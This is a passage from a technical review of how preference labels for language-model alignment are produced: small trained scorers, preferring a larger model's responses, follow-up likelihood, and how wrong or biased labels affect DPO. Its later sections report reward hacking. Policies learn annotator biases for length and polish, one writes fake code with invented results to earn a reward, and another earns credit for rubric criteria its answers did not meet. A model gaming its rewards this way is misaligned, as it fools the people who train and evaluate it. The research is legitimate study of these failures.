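| Method | What the model receives | What decides the label | What people supply |
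|---|---|---|---|
| Trained scorer | A prompt and one response at a time | The higher score | Thousands of labeled pairs |
| Delta learning | A prompt to answer | Which model wrote the response | A judgment about which model is better |
| Follow-up likelihood | A conversation and a possible next message from the user | How probable that message is | The wording of the message |

### A scorer with 125 million parameters

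Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used OPT-125M, a base model from 2022, as the annotator. It is less than a fiftieth the size of LLaMA-7B, whose prompted harmlessness labels produced a reward model that did worse than chance. They split about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data into two halves. They kept the human labels on the first half and trained OPT-125M on it, first to imitate the preferred responses and then with DPO. They then hid the human labels on the second half and used the trained model to produce new ones.

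They did this without asking the model anything, by using the reward that DPO builds into the model it trains. For a response y to a prompt x, this implicit reward is

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π is the model after DPO and π₀ is the same model just before it. The program computes r for both responses and marks the one with the higher value as preferred. Suppose DPO raised the log-probability of Response A from −80 to −78 and lowered that of Response B from −60 to −61. With β = 0.1, the rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so A gets the label, although the model is still far more likely to write B. Dividing by π₀ removes the advantage that short or ordinary responses have because they are easy to predict.

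Tao and Li then trained larger policies on these labels, and trained comparison policies on the same pairs with the original human labels. They measured each policy by gold reward, the average score a separate, larger reward model gave its responses.

| Policy | Scorer's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |
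| Gemma 7B | 7.49 | 7.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.90 | 7.19 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.52 | 8.20 |

The scorer's labels also did better on summaries of Reddit posts, for all four sizes of OPT. When GPT-4 compared the two kinds of policy on 100 dialogue prompts, each won about half the time. The researchers repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five other random splits of the data, and the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The smaller variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.35, more than twice the gap between the averages, so the evidence for that policy supports a tie better than a win.

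Using a larger scorer made little difference. The OPT-1.3B policy reached 4.78 with labels from a scorer of its own size and 4.91 with labels from a trained Llama 3 8B. It reached only 4.52 with labels from GPT-4, which was given a prompt by Lee and colleagues. The comparison with GPT-4 favors the scorers, because they were trained on about 50,000 human labels from the same dataset and GPT-4 was given none. It shows that labeled examples can make up for a large gap in capability on one dataset, but it is weak evidence of which model judges responses better in general.

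### Why 60.6% agreement was enough

The scorer's labels agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. To find out how much the disagreements mattered, Tao and Li reversed a random 39.4% of the human labels, which gave the same rate of agreement. The policy trained on these labels scored 3.91, while the policy trained on the scorer's labels scored 4.84. The scorer's errors were therefore much less harmful than random ones.

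The researchers also trained a policy only on the pairs where the scorer's labels differed from the human labels. It scored 4.01, up from about 2.2 for the untrained model. Part of this rise may come from imitation, because every policy first learned to imitate the responses marked as preferred. But a policy trained the same way on randomly chosen pairs with reversed human labels fell to 1.53.

The likely explanation is that the scorer made most of its errors on close pairs. Where it agreed with people, the preferred and rejected responses had average gold rewards of 5.93 and 3.66, respectively. Where it disagreed, the averages were 5.17 and 5.53, and the gold reward model agreed with the scorer on 44.3% of pairs. The disputed pairs were also harder for GPT-4. When asked the same question ten times, it gave its majority answer 66% of the time on those pairs and 84% on the others.

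Some of the scorer's apparent errors may be mistakes by the human annotators. In one pair, a user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The human annotator preferred a reply that only asked whether the user meant benefits or nutrients, while the scorer preferred one that named kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage.

### Weighting labels by confidence

Tao and Li gave every label the same influence in training, whether the scorer's two rewards were far apart or almost equal. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, changed this. They replaced the last layer of a small model with one that outputs a single number, trained it on human labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, and used the gap between two scores to decide how much each pair should count:

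weight = 2 × (σ(s⁺ − s⁻) − 0.5)

Here s⁺ is the higher score and s⁻ the lower. The weight multiplies the pair's loss. It is 0 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the gap grows.

Suppose the scorer gives Response A in the Moon example 1.2 and Response B 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the scorer's estimate of the chance that people would prefer A is 69%. The weight is 2 × (0.69 − 0.5), or 0.38. Every pair has a loss of 0.69 at the start of DPO, and the weight reduces this pair's loss to 0.26. A pair with a gap of 3 gets a weight of 0.91 and a pair with a gap of 0.1 gets 0.05, so the first counts about 18 times as much as the second. If the scorer's probabilities are accurate, the weight equals the chance that the label is right minus the chance that it is wrong (here, 0.69 − 0.31).

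Afzali and colleagues trained OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B as scorers on 30% of each dataset and used them to label the rest. They measured how often a reward model scored the trained policy's response above that of the fine-tuned model it started from. Across three datasets, three training methods and two policies of 13 and 14 billion parameters, this win rate averaged 69.1% with weighted labels, 65.7% with labels made by Tao and Li's method, and 65.8% with human labels for the same pairs.

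The method also did at least as well as policies trained on human labels for the whole dataset. With 30% of the human labels, it averaged 68.8% against 66.4% for OPT-1.3B, and 70.6% against 65.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. With 20%, it reached 70.3% against 69.7%, a difference too small to mean much. A more practical comparison is with training the policy directly on the same human labels. Weighted labels from the scorer gave better results than that at every split the researchers tried.

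Afzali and colleagues changed both the scorer and the weighting, so either or both could explain their gain over Tao and Li's method. Their scorers agreed with people on 63–69% of pairs, compared with 52–57% for their versions of Tao and Li's scorer. Tao and Li reported 60.6% agreement for the original and saw no difference between the two kinds of scorer in the resulting policies (4.86 against 4.84), so the baseline may have been weaker than the original. Afzali and colleagues describe the baseline's labeling rule as the ratio π/π₀ in one place and as a comparison of raw probabilities, which favor short responses, in another.

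Weighting seems to help beyond this. With the same kind of scorer, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 60.8% on the dialogue data without weights and 72.7% with them. But the paper's baselines are unstable. Qwen2.5-7B trained on human labels has a win rate of 61.8% in one comparison and 71.1% in another, for what appears to be the same set-up, and this difference is larger than most of the reported gains. Each result also comes from a single training run. The effect's direction is plausible and fairly consistent across models, but its size is uncertain.

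High confidence also doesn't guarantee a sensible label. One user in the data wanted to get away with not paying taxes. The scorer preferred "You can download it from your browser" to a reply with a link to a website, and the pair's weight was 0.9999.

### Where trained scorers fail

Both studies tested scorers under favorable conditions. The scorer's human training labels came from the same dataset as the pairs it later labeled. The tasks were mostly short dialogues and summaries, and Tao and Li limited test responses to 256 tokens. The studies measured success largely with other reward models, which learn from similar preference data and may share the scorer's biases. GPT-4's comparisons also favored weighted labels on average, which partly addresses this concern.

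A scorer does much worse when the policy writes new response pairs as it learns, instead of training on fixed pairs as in ordinary DPO. Afzali and colleagues tried this with a 3-billion-parameter policy and had the scorer label each new pair. The trained policy beat its starting model on 55% of dialogue prompts but only 46% of summaries, so training made the summaries slightly worse. Leaving out the weights gave nearly the same results. When an existing reward model supplied the labels, the trained policy won on 85% of dialogue prompts and 67% of summaries. That model also had 0.5 billion parameters, so the scorer's small size was not the obstacle. The researchers attribute the failure to the policy's new responses, which differed from those the scorer had trained on.

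A scorer can't switch criteria from pair to pair either, as a prompted annotator can when a developer tells it which one applies, because the balance of its training labels fixes how it weighs them. Changing that balance from an even mix to 80% helpfulness and 20% harmlessness raised the policy's win rate on helpfulness from 63.6% to 67.1% and lowered its win rate on harmlessness from 60.5% to 56.1%. A scorer also passes on errors in its training labels. When the researchers raised the share of deliberately mislabeled harmful examples in the scorer's training data from 5% to 20%, the win rate on harmlessness fell from 69.3% to 65.1%.

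Larger fine-tuned annotators had shown a similar limit earlier. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested open models that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge responses. These models could beat GPT-4 on data like their training data but did worse than it on other kinds of evaluation. Huang and colleagues concluded that such a model works as a classifier for one task. GPT-4 is no longer a demanding standard, but newer results show a similar limit. For example, the activation probe trained on LLMBar made verdicts worse on another benchmark.

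Each new criterion therefore needs new human labels. On harmlessness, OPT-125M agreed with people on 62.6% of pairs after training on a tenth of the data (about 3,600 pairs) and on 67.2% after training on 30% (about 10,800 pairs). More data brought little further improvement. A larger model raised average agreement only slightly, from 62.5% with Qwen2.5-0.5B to 65.7% with the 7-billion-parameter version.

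Lee and colleagues estimated that a human label costs 67 cents, so 10,800 labels would cost about $7,200. A capable prompted model can now label 100,000 pairs for less than $1,000, so a trained scorer saves money only if the human labels already exist. Otherwise, it makes sense mainly when a prompt can't capture the criterion, the data must stay on the developer's own machines, or the developer needs a very large number of labels.

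### Preferring the stronger model's response

Developers can also label preferences without comparing responses. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had a larger and a smaller model from the same family answer each prompt, and always marked the larger model's response as preferred. As in *RLCD*, the label depends on how each response was produced, but here the two responses come from different models rather than different cues.

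The researchers applied DPO to the fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 8B, using about 265,000 such pairs. The original Tülu 3 recipe took responses from much stronger models and used GPT-4o to score them, at a cost of about $10,000.

| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
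| Qwen2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original data, scored by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The two Qwen models used for the best result averaged 57.5 and 45.8 on these benchmarks, and the policy scored well above both. When GPT-4o relabeled the same pairs, its labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of them, and a policy trained on those labels scored 62.9.

A policy can surpass its examples because DPO learns from the difference between two responses. Geng and colleagues demonstrated this by counting bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about six per response. Fine-tuning it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the number to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two raised it to 81, as the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1. Learning from differences can therefore overshoot, since nothing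 in the pairs indicated how many headings were too many.

The researchers proved a version of the idea for simple yes-or-no classifiers. In their model, a student learns to prefer the answers of one teacher to those of a worse one. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a classifier's parameters and the correct ones, so that a perfect classifier has α = 1. The useful part of the training signal is

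(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²)

where c is the better teacher, r the worse one and 0 the student. Training helps if this exceeds a noise term, which is large when the difference between the teachers' errors happens to reinforce the student's own. The teachers may both be worse than the student, because only the difference between them appears in the formula.

With teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, the useful signal is 0.096 for a student that is right 80% of the time, but only 0.007 for one that is right 95% of the time. The better the student is, the less it can learn this way and the more easily noise can dominate. In the proof, the noise is usually small because the teachers' errors point in random directions, which rarely line up in a model with thousands of parameters.

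### When the size rule works

The preferred model must be clearly better than the other. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The policy improved as the average rating gap between the two models grew, up to about 0.55 points, and then leveled off. Preferring the 72-billion-parameter model to the 32- or 14-billion one left the policy worse than before training. The researchers suspect that both models' responses in these pairs were far better than the policy's own, and that DPO taught the policy to avoid good behavior along with bad.

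The preferred model also has to be good enough in absolute terms. Responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than the policy, helped less than you would expect from how much better they were than the 0.5-billion-parameter model's responses. Once the preferred responses were about as good as the policy's own, improving them further helped little.

Above all, the larger model has to be better on the criterion that matters. Qwen2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion-parameter version, with an average resistance score of 57.6 compared with 71.1. Always preferring the 3B model's responses lowered the policy's resistance from 90.1 to 74.7, while the original Tülu 3 data lowered it only to 79.1. The pairs improved general ability, but their labels were wrong for safety. With the criteria in the Moon example, the size rule might favor responses with fewer factual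 errors, but there is no reason to expect it to favor brevity.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a large-scale use of the method. The developers wanted preference pairs with long written reasoning, but few open models made such reasoning available, so they lacked the varied responses that a prompted annotator normally compares. Instead, for each of 200,000 prompts, they labeled the response from Qwen3 32B as preferred to the one from Qwen3 0.6B. Training their own model to imitate the larger model's responses had made it worse, but DPO on the pairs improved the 7-billion-parameter version on 11 of 17 measures. Its score rose from 69.6 to 74.6 on a 2024 mathematics competition and from 67.8 to 75.1 on a coding test. Its scores on two tests of instruction following fell by about two points. For their non-reasoning models, the developers had more sources of responses, so they added pairs labeled by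 a prompted model and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

### Labels that are too easy to guess

The proof assumes that the two teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. Real models have consistent habits, and with a fixed pair of models, the same habits separate the preferred response from the rejected one throughout the data. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how much this gives away. If one model shows some feature, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its responses and the other in a share p_r, a rule that looks only at this feature recovers the label with accuracy

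½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

When 70% of the larger model's responses and 30% of the smaller model's contain bullet points, a rule that uses bullet points to identify the larger model's response is right 70% of the time, however many pairs are collected. The policy can then satisfy the training objective by learning to use bullet points.

Curci and colleagues found that such giveaways were common. Qwen3 4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B. In a dataset labeled by a prompted annotator, the preferred response was longer in 55% of pairs. Pairs of OLMo 2 models had no such difference in length but differed in formatting. On grade-school mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only features such as bold text ranked a random preferred answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and essentially always for another.

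Policies trained on data from a fixed pair of models performed poorly. The fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B gained 4.8 points on average from the prompted annotator's data but lost 0.1 from fixed-pair data, averaged over several pairs. Six other policies showed a similar gap. During training, the policies learned to distinguish preferred from rejected responses much more reliably with the fixed pairs, but this didn't improve their benchmark scores. That pattern fits the explanation, but the researchers did not test it directly by removing the giveaway features and retraining.

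These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the original data on both Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The two studies used different policies and pairs of models, and they handled length differently. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the preferred responses were shorter on average, probably because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the limit. Some of Geng and colleagues' gains may therefore have come from training the policy to avoid long, repetitive responses, but no one has tested this.

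Using more models helps somewhat. Curci and colleagues ranked nine models by their benchmark scores and drew each pair from different levels of the ranking, so that no single model's style always marked the preferred response. The average gain rose from 0.8 points with fixed pairs to 2.0 for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2 1.5B, but it did not rise for Mistral 7B. All three gains remained well below those from the prompted annotator's data. Developers who want to use delta learning can run the classifier check before training. If length and formatting predict nearly every label, the policy will probably learn those features.

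### Scoring by the user's next message

Follow-up likelihood needs only a model that can predict text. A program places each response in the conversation, adds a fixed next message from the user, such as "Thanks, that answers my question", and measures the log-probability the model gives that message. The program then labels the response that makes the message more probable as the preferred one. Developers can also subtract the log-probability of a message expressing dissatisfaction, such as "That's not what I asked".

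*Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) found that follow-up likelihood could match strong reward models trained on human or GPT-4 labels across several benchmarks. Further training on written feedback improved the reward signal. The result fits Dsouza and Kovatchev's finding that small models' word probabilities tracked human preferences better than their stated answers did.

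This method judges responses by how users tend to react, and a developer can adjust that criterion only by rewording the message. It suits conversational helpfulness better than accuracy, because people often thank someone for a wrong answer. In the Moon example, a user who asks why we always see the same side may be just as pleased with the friendly reply that says the Moon doesn't rotate. For harmful requests, the labels could even favor the harmful answer, since the user is more likely to be grateful for it than for a refusal.

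## What wrong labels do to the trained model

Wrong labels can do different amounts of harm at the same flip rate. The errors of Tao and Li's small scorer did much less damage than the same number of random errors, but other errors do more. Much depends on whether the wrong labels share a pattern that the policy can learn.

### Random errors

Suppose people prefer Response A to Response B with probability p, and the annotator's label contradicts the human choice with probability e, whatever the responses contain. A label for A is then either a correct label when people prefer A or a wrong one when they prefer B. Its probability is

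(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

Random errors at a flip rate of e therefore shrink the distance between the share of labels favoring a response and one half by a factor of 1 − 2e. If people prefer A 90% of the time, 72% of labels favor A at a flip rate of 22%, and 60% do at a flip rate of 37.3%. Most labels still favor A, so with enough of them a reward model would rank the two responses correctly, but it would underestimate the difference between them. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in scores falls from 2.2 to about 1.0 at the lower flip rate and 0.4 at the higher one. In RLHF, the policy also moves less, because the score gap shrinks while the penalty for drifting from the starting model stays the same.

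Random labeling errors also raise the number of pairs needed. The sampling error in an average of n labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so if the distance to be measured is smaller by a factor of 1 − 2e, the same relative precision takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for random flips.

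| Label agreement | Flip rate | Pairs needed, relative to correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.6 times |
| 78.0% | 22.0% | 3.2 times |
| 70% | 30% | 6.3 times |
| 62.7% | 37.3% | 15.5 times |
| 55% | 45% | 100 times |
| 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

The rows for 78.0% and 62.7% are for the largest and smallest PaLM 2 annotators. By this estimate, the small one needs nearly five times as many pairs as the large one. The factors are most accurate when people are almost evenly split on a pair. For a pair with p = 0.9, a fuller calculation gives factors of about 7 and 41 instead of 3.2 and 15.5, because very few correct labels would be enough to settle such a clear case.

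The estimate assumes that the human labels are correct. If they contain random errors, label agreement understates the annotator's accuracy. Suppose each human label is right 85% of the time. Two people would then agree on 74.5% of pairs, which is close to what earlier researchers estimated for the summarization data. An annotator with 78.0% agreement would be right on 90% of pairs, and one with 62.7% agreement on 68%. The factors fall to 1.6 and 7.6, but the small annotator still needs nearly five times as many pairs because the human errors change both factors by the same proportion.

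The estimate also assumes that errors are independent of one another and of the content of the responses. Real annotators often violate this assumption, and the consequences are more serious when they do.

### Errors with a pattern

*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the constant flip rate with one that depends on the features of the two items compared. The derivation above then applies to each kind of pair separately. More labels help the model learn the correct preference for pairs with a flip rate below one half, but increase its confidence in the wrong preference when the rate is above one half.

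Suppose the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, and the annotator mislabels 10% of those pairs and 70% of the others. Its overall label agreement is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%, but when the shorter response is better, the labels favor the longer one 70% of the time, and more pairs would not change that. If the same 28% error rate were spread randomly across all pairs, a reward model could learn to rank every pair correctly with enough data.

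A simple example is a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting such a model is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Random errors push the weights in all directions and mostly cancel out, but an annotator that favors longer responses consistently pushes the weight on length upward. The policy can then get a higher score by writing more.

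If label agreement is below 50% overall, 1 − 2e is negative and training teaches the model the reverse of what people want. LLaMA-7B's harmlessness labels produced a reward model with 35.6% agreement, which is as informative as 64.4% but in the wrong direction. A human-labeled sample would reveal this, and the developer could then reverse the labels. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes a similar result for rubrics. Negating the criteria cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some criteria out did only gradual damage.

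Annotation failures differ in which pairs they mislabel:

| Failure | Pairs with wrong labels | Effect of more pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by slot, with responses in random order | Half of the pairs decided by slot | Errors average out |
| Guessing when a pair is too hard | Half of the pairs guessed | Errors average out |
| Favoring length or polish | Those where the shorter or plainer response is better | The bias remains |
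| Replacing a stated criterion with another | Those where the two criteria disagree | The bias remains |
| Reading "less harmful" as "more harmful" | Most pairs | Training teaches the reverse more firmly |

Position bias is harmless only if the order of the responses is random. If a pipeline always shows the same model's response first, an annotator that favors the first response will favor that model's style, and the policy can learn that style.

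### The PaLM 2 study

Lee and colleagues' summarization experiment is a useful check on this theory because position bias was a large part of the smallest annotator's problem. They used a PaLM 2 XS fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts as the policy, and either PaLM 2 L or an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 XS as the annotator. They did not train a policy on labels from the middle-sized PaLM 2 S.

| | PaLM 2 L | PaLM 2 S | PaLM 2 XS |
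|---|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | 78.0% | 73.8% | 62.7% |
| Pairs with the same slot chosen in both orders | 18% | 21% | 56% |
| Slot it usually favored on those pairs | First (94%) | Second (91%) | Second (99%) |
| Reward model's agreement with people | 74.2% | – | 66.4% |
| Policy preferred to the starting model | 71% | – | 68% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | – | 59% |

A 15-point gap in label agreement became a 3-point gap between the policies, with a p-value of 0.07. One likely reason is that the researchers handled position bias by training the reward model on probabilities averaged over both orders. Suppose the small annotator gives a summary a 90% chance of being better when it comes second and 14% when it comes first. The average is 52%. When label agreement is measured, this counts as a full vote for that summary, but it trains the reward model only to give the two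 summaries almost equal scores, so a wrong label of this kind does almost no damage.

The earlier formula can be adjusted for pairs that have no influence. If these make up a share s of all pairs, and the annotator is right on a share q of the rest, training needs about 1 / [(1 − s)(2q − 1)²] times as many pairs as it would with correct labels. For the small annotator, s is 0.56 and q is about 0.79, which gives 6.8. For the large one, s is 0.18 and q is about 0.84, which gives 2.6. The small annotator therefore needs about 2.6 times as many pairs as the large one, down from nearly five times before the adjustment. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the annotators were only guessing on the pairs where they chose the same slot twice.

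The experiment also had plenty of data. The human preference dataset contains 92,000 comparisons, including some held out for testing. By the adjusted formula, the small annotator's labels were equivalent to at most about 13,000 correct labels, and the large annotator's to at most about 35,000. Even 13,000 correct labels may have been enough for a reward model of this size to learn most of what it could about summaries.

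The reward models' results are consistent with random errors averaging out. The models' agreement with people differed by 8 points, about half the gap between the labels they were trained on. The model trained on the small annotator's labels even agreed with people more often than the labels did (66.4% against 62.7%). These figures come from different pairs, but the comparison probably understates the improvement, because the researchers measured label agreement on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for which the human annotators had been confident and describe no such filter for the reward models' test.

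Other parts of the procedure may have helped the weaker policy or hidden its weakness. For each policy, the researchers picked the final version from four candidates. They used another language model to judge how often each candidate beat the starting model, and they read about a dozen examples. This selection could have screened out versions that had learned the annotator's mistakes.

The comparison was also imprecise. The researchers compared both policies with the same starting model but did not report a direct comparison between them. In their test of two annotation prompts, the resulting policies beat the starting model 63% and 67% of the time, but raters preferred the second policy 59% of the time when they compared the two directly. Two policies can therefore score similarly against a weak baseline even when raters clearly prefer one of them. The 67% policy also appears to have had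 the same set-up as the one that scored 71% in the main test. If so, results for one set-up varied by 4 points, which is more than the 3 points in question.

Changing how the small annotator gave feedback made a larger difference than replacing it with the large one. When PaLM 2 XS scored each response directly during reinforcement learning, people preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 74% of the time. They preferred it to the policy trained on PaLM 2 XS's pairwise labels 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scores help because they bypass the reward model, which becomes outdated as the policy changes. Direct scoring may also help because an annotator that sees one response at a time can't favor a response for its position in a pair.

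The study supports using a weak annotator when its errors are mostly position bias and the task's stated criteria are close to what the annotator would prefer without them. It provides no evidence for using an annotator that misreads the criteria.

### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can add label errors deliberately to vary the flip rate while keeping everything else the same. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to define the correct label for every pair. They corrupted 5% to 50% of the labels, trained a 770-million-parameter policy with DPO, and measured how often the reward model scored the trained policy's responses above the starting model's. They repeated each experiment with 5 to 10 random seeds, on summaries and on helpful dialogue.

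When the flip rate was below 30%, raising it by 10 points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The policies still won more than half of the comparisons at a flip rate of 45%, but less than half with coin-flip labels. This roughly matches the formula, in which going from 20% to 30% about doubles the number of pairs needed and going from 40% to 45% quadruples it.

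A mathematical result by Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, points the same way. They analyze a family of losses that includes DPO, under simplifying assumptions about how a model represents its inputs. If the two kinds of example are well separated, the trained model makes very few errors on new pairs for any flip rate up to

½ − C √(log N / N)

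where N is the number of pairs and C is larger when the examples are less distinct. Apart from the logarithm, solving this for N gives the same 1/(1 − 2e)² growth. Flips thus do little harm when the preferences are clear and the data ample, and much more when the two responses are hard to tell apart.

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error: random flips, flips that were more likely on close pairs, and random errors in each response's score. At the same flip rate, all three did about the same harm. This seems to conflict with Tao and Li's finding that their scorer's errors did much less harm than random flips. The difference may arise because Gao and colleagues deliberately introduced wrong labels, whereas Tao and Li counted a label as wrong whenever it differed from the human one, even if the human had made the mistake. None of the three kinds of error Gao and colleagues tested consistently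 favored a feature such as length, so their result does not show that the kind of error never matters.

The formula also leaves out differences between models. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which the trained model receives a right-or-wrong reward for each answer instead of preference labels. When researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of math problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. In other experiments, random errors lowered final accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 points when training length was fixed. A developer therefore can't rely on training longer to undo random errors.

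### Losses that allow for wrong labels

If the developer knows the flip rate, a change to the loss can correct for random errors. Let L(y⁺, y⁻) be the DPO loss for a pair as labeled and L(y⁻, y⁺) the loss with the label reversed. Chowdhury and colleagues use

corrected loss = [ (1 − e) L(y⁺, y⁻) − e L(y⁻, y⁺) ] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the loss with correct labels. The terms for the wrong direction cancel, and the coefficients of the others add up to (1 − e)² − e², which is 1 − 2e. An older method, conservative DPO, adds the second term instead of subtracting it. This makes the model less confident but doesn't remove the bias that flips introduce into the loss.

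Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to complete movie reviews in a positive tone, with 40% of the 10,000 training labels flipped. A separate model scored the reviews for positive sentiment. After 1,000 training steps, the average score was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with the corrected loss, which matched ordinary DPO trained on correct labels. This was an easy case because the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. The corrected loss removes the bias from wrong labels, but the number of pairs needed still grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the label error rate.

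Simpler remedies are less effective. Gao and colleagues found that keeping the policy closer to its starting point generally did not help and sometimes made things worse. Dropping low-confidence pairs helped when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though the best threshold removed more than half of the data. It did not help when labels were flipped at random, because confident pairs were just as likely to be mislabeled. The researchers took the confidence scores from the same reward model that defined the correct labels, so a developer with only a weak annotator should expect a smaller benefit.

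Newer methods estimate which individual labels are wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped, ignores the pair if the probability is one half, and can reverse the label if it is higher. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is correct, flipped or a tie, and did better than the alternatives on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 5% to 30% of labels swapped. In tests in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), PLC-DPO caught nearly all the flipped labels but also flagged 14–18% of the correct ones, and about two-thirds of the labels it flagged were correct.

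Developers need some idea of what share of the labels are wrong to decide how strongly to correct for them. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that settings that worked best with few wrong labels held up less well with many. Reliability-Weighted DPO had the lowest error both for random flips and for some flips that depended on features, but its developers tuned it on correctly labeled data.

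Without such data, these methods are unlikely to detect errors caused by a consistent bias, because they identify a wrong label by its conflict with the pattern in the rest of the dataset. If the annotator nearly always prefers the longer response, the wrong labels fit the pattern, and the few correct labels that favor a shorter response look like mistakes.

### When the policy learns the annotator's mistakes

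Bias can do more damage when the policy writes new responses during training, because it can then produce more and more of whatever the annotator wrongly rewards. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B with a program that marked each answer right or wrong, and added different errors to the program.

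Random errors at moderate rates delayed learning but hardly changed the final result. Wrongly rejecting good answers was often harmless too. When the program rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Wrongly *accepting* bad answers did more harm. One version of the program accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", and another accepted any that contained "python". Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with a correct program, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". Training only stalled with "Certainly", because the model could add the word to an otherwise sound calculation. To earn the "python" reward, the model wrote what looked like code, followed by an invented result.

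Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the rewarded feature appears at the start of training and whether answers with that feature are more or less accurate than the model's other answers. When the feature is common and answers with it are less accurate, the model collapses. The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A program that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it left the models worse at arithmetic.

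These errors were artificial and the task was simple, with rewards for single answers instead of preference pairs. But an annotator that favors polish gives the policy a similar opportunity, and the result probably depends on whether polished responses tend to be better by the stated criteria. Gupta and Joshi describe a more realistic annotator that checked medical answers against a rubric. With a weak annotator, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong annotator.

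In ordinary DPO, the annotator labels every pair before training begins, so the policy cannot search for new responses that fool the annotator. The policy still learns any bias in the labels. When training uses new responses, occasional correct feedback can help. Egashira and colleagues found that feedback from a correct program on every tenth step prevented most of the damage when training had stalled, but they needed it on every second step to prevent collapse.

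### Gains from meaningless rewards

A policy that improves after training is not proof that the labels were any good. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with rewards that ranged from correct to meaningless. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by the following amounts:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
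| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The coin flips contained no information about which answers were right, so the gain must have come from something else in the training. Before training, the model wrote its reasoning as computer code in 65% of its answers, without running the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, it used code in more than 90% of answers. Shao and colleagues attribute this increase to the training algorithm's limit on the size of updates, which can favor behavior that is already common even when rewards are random.

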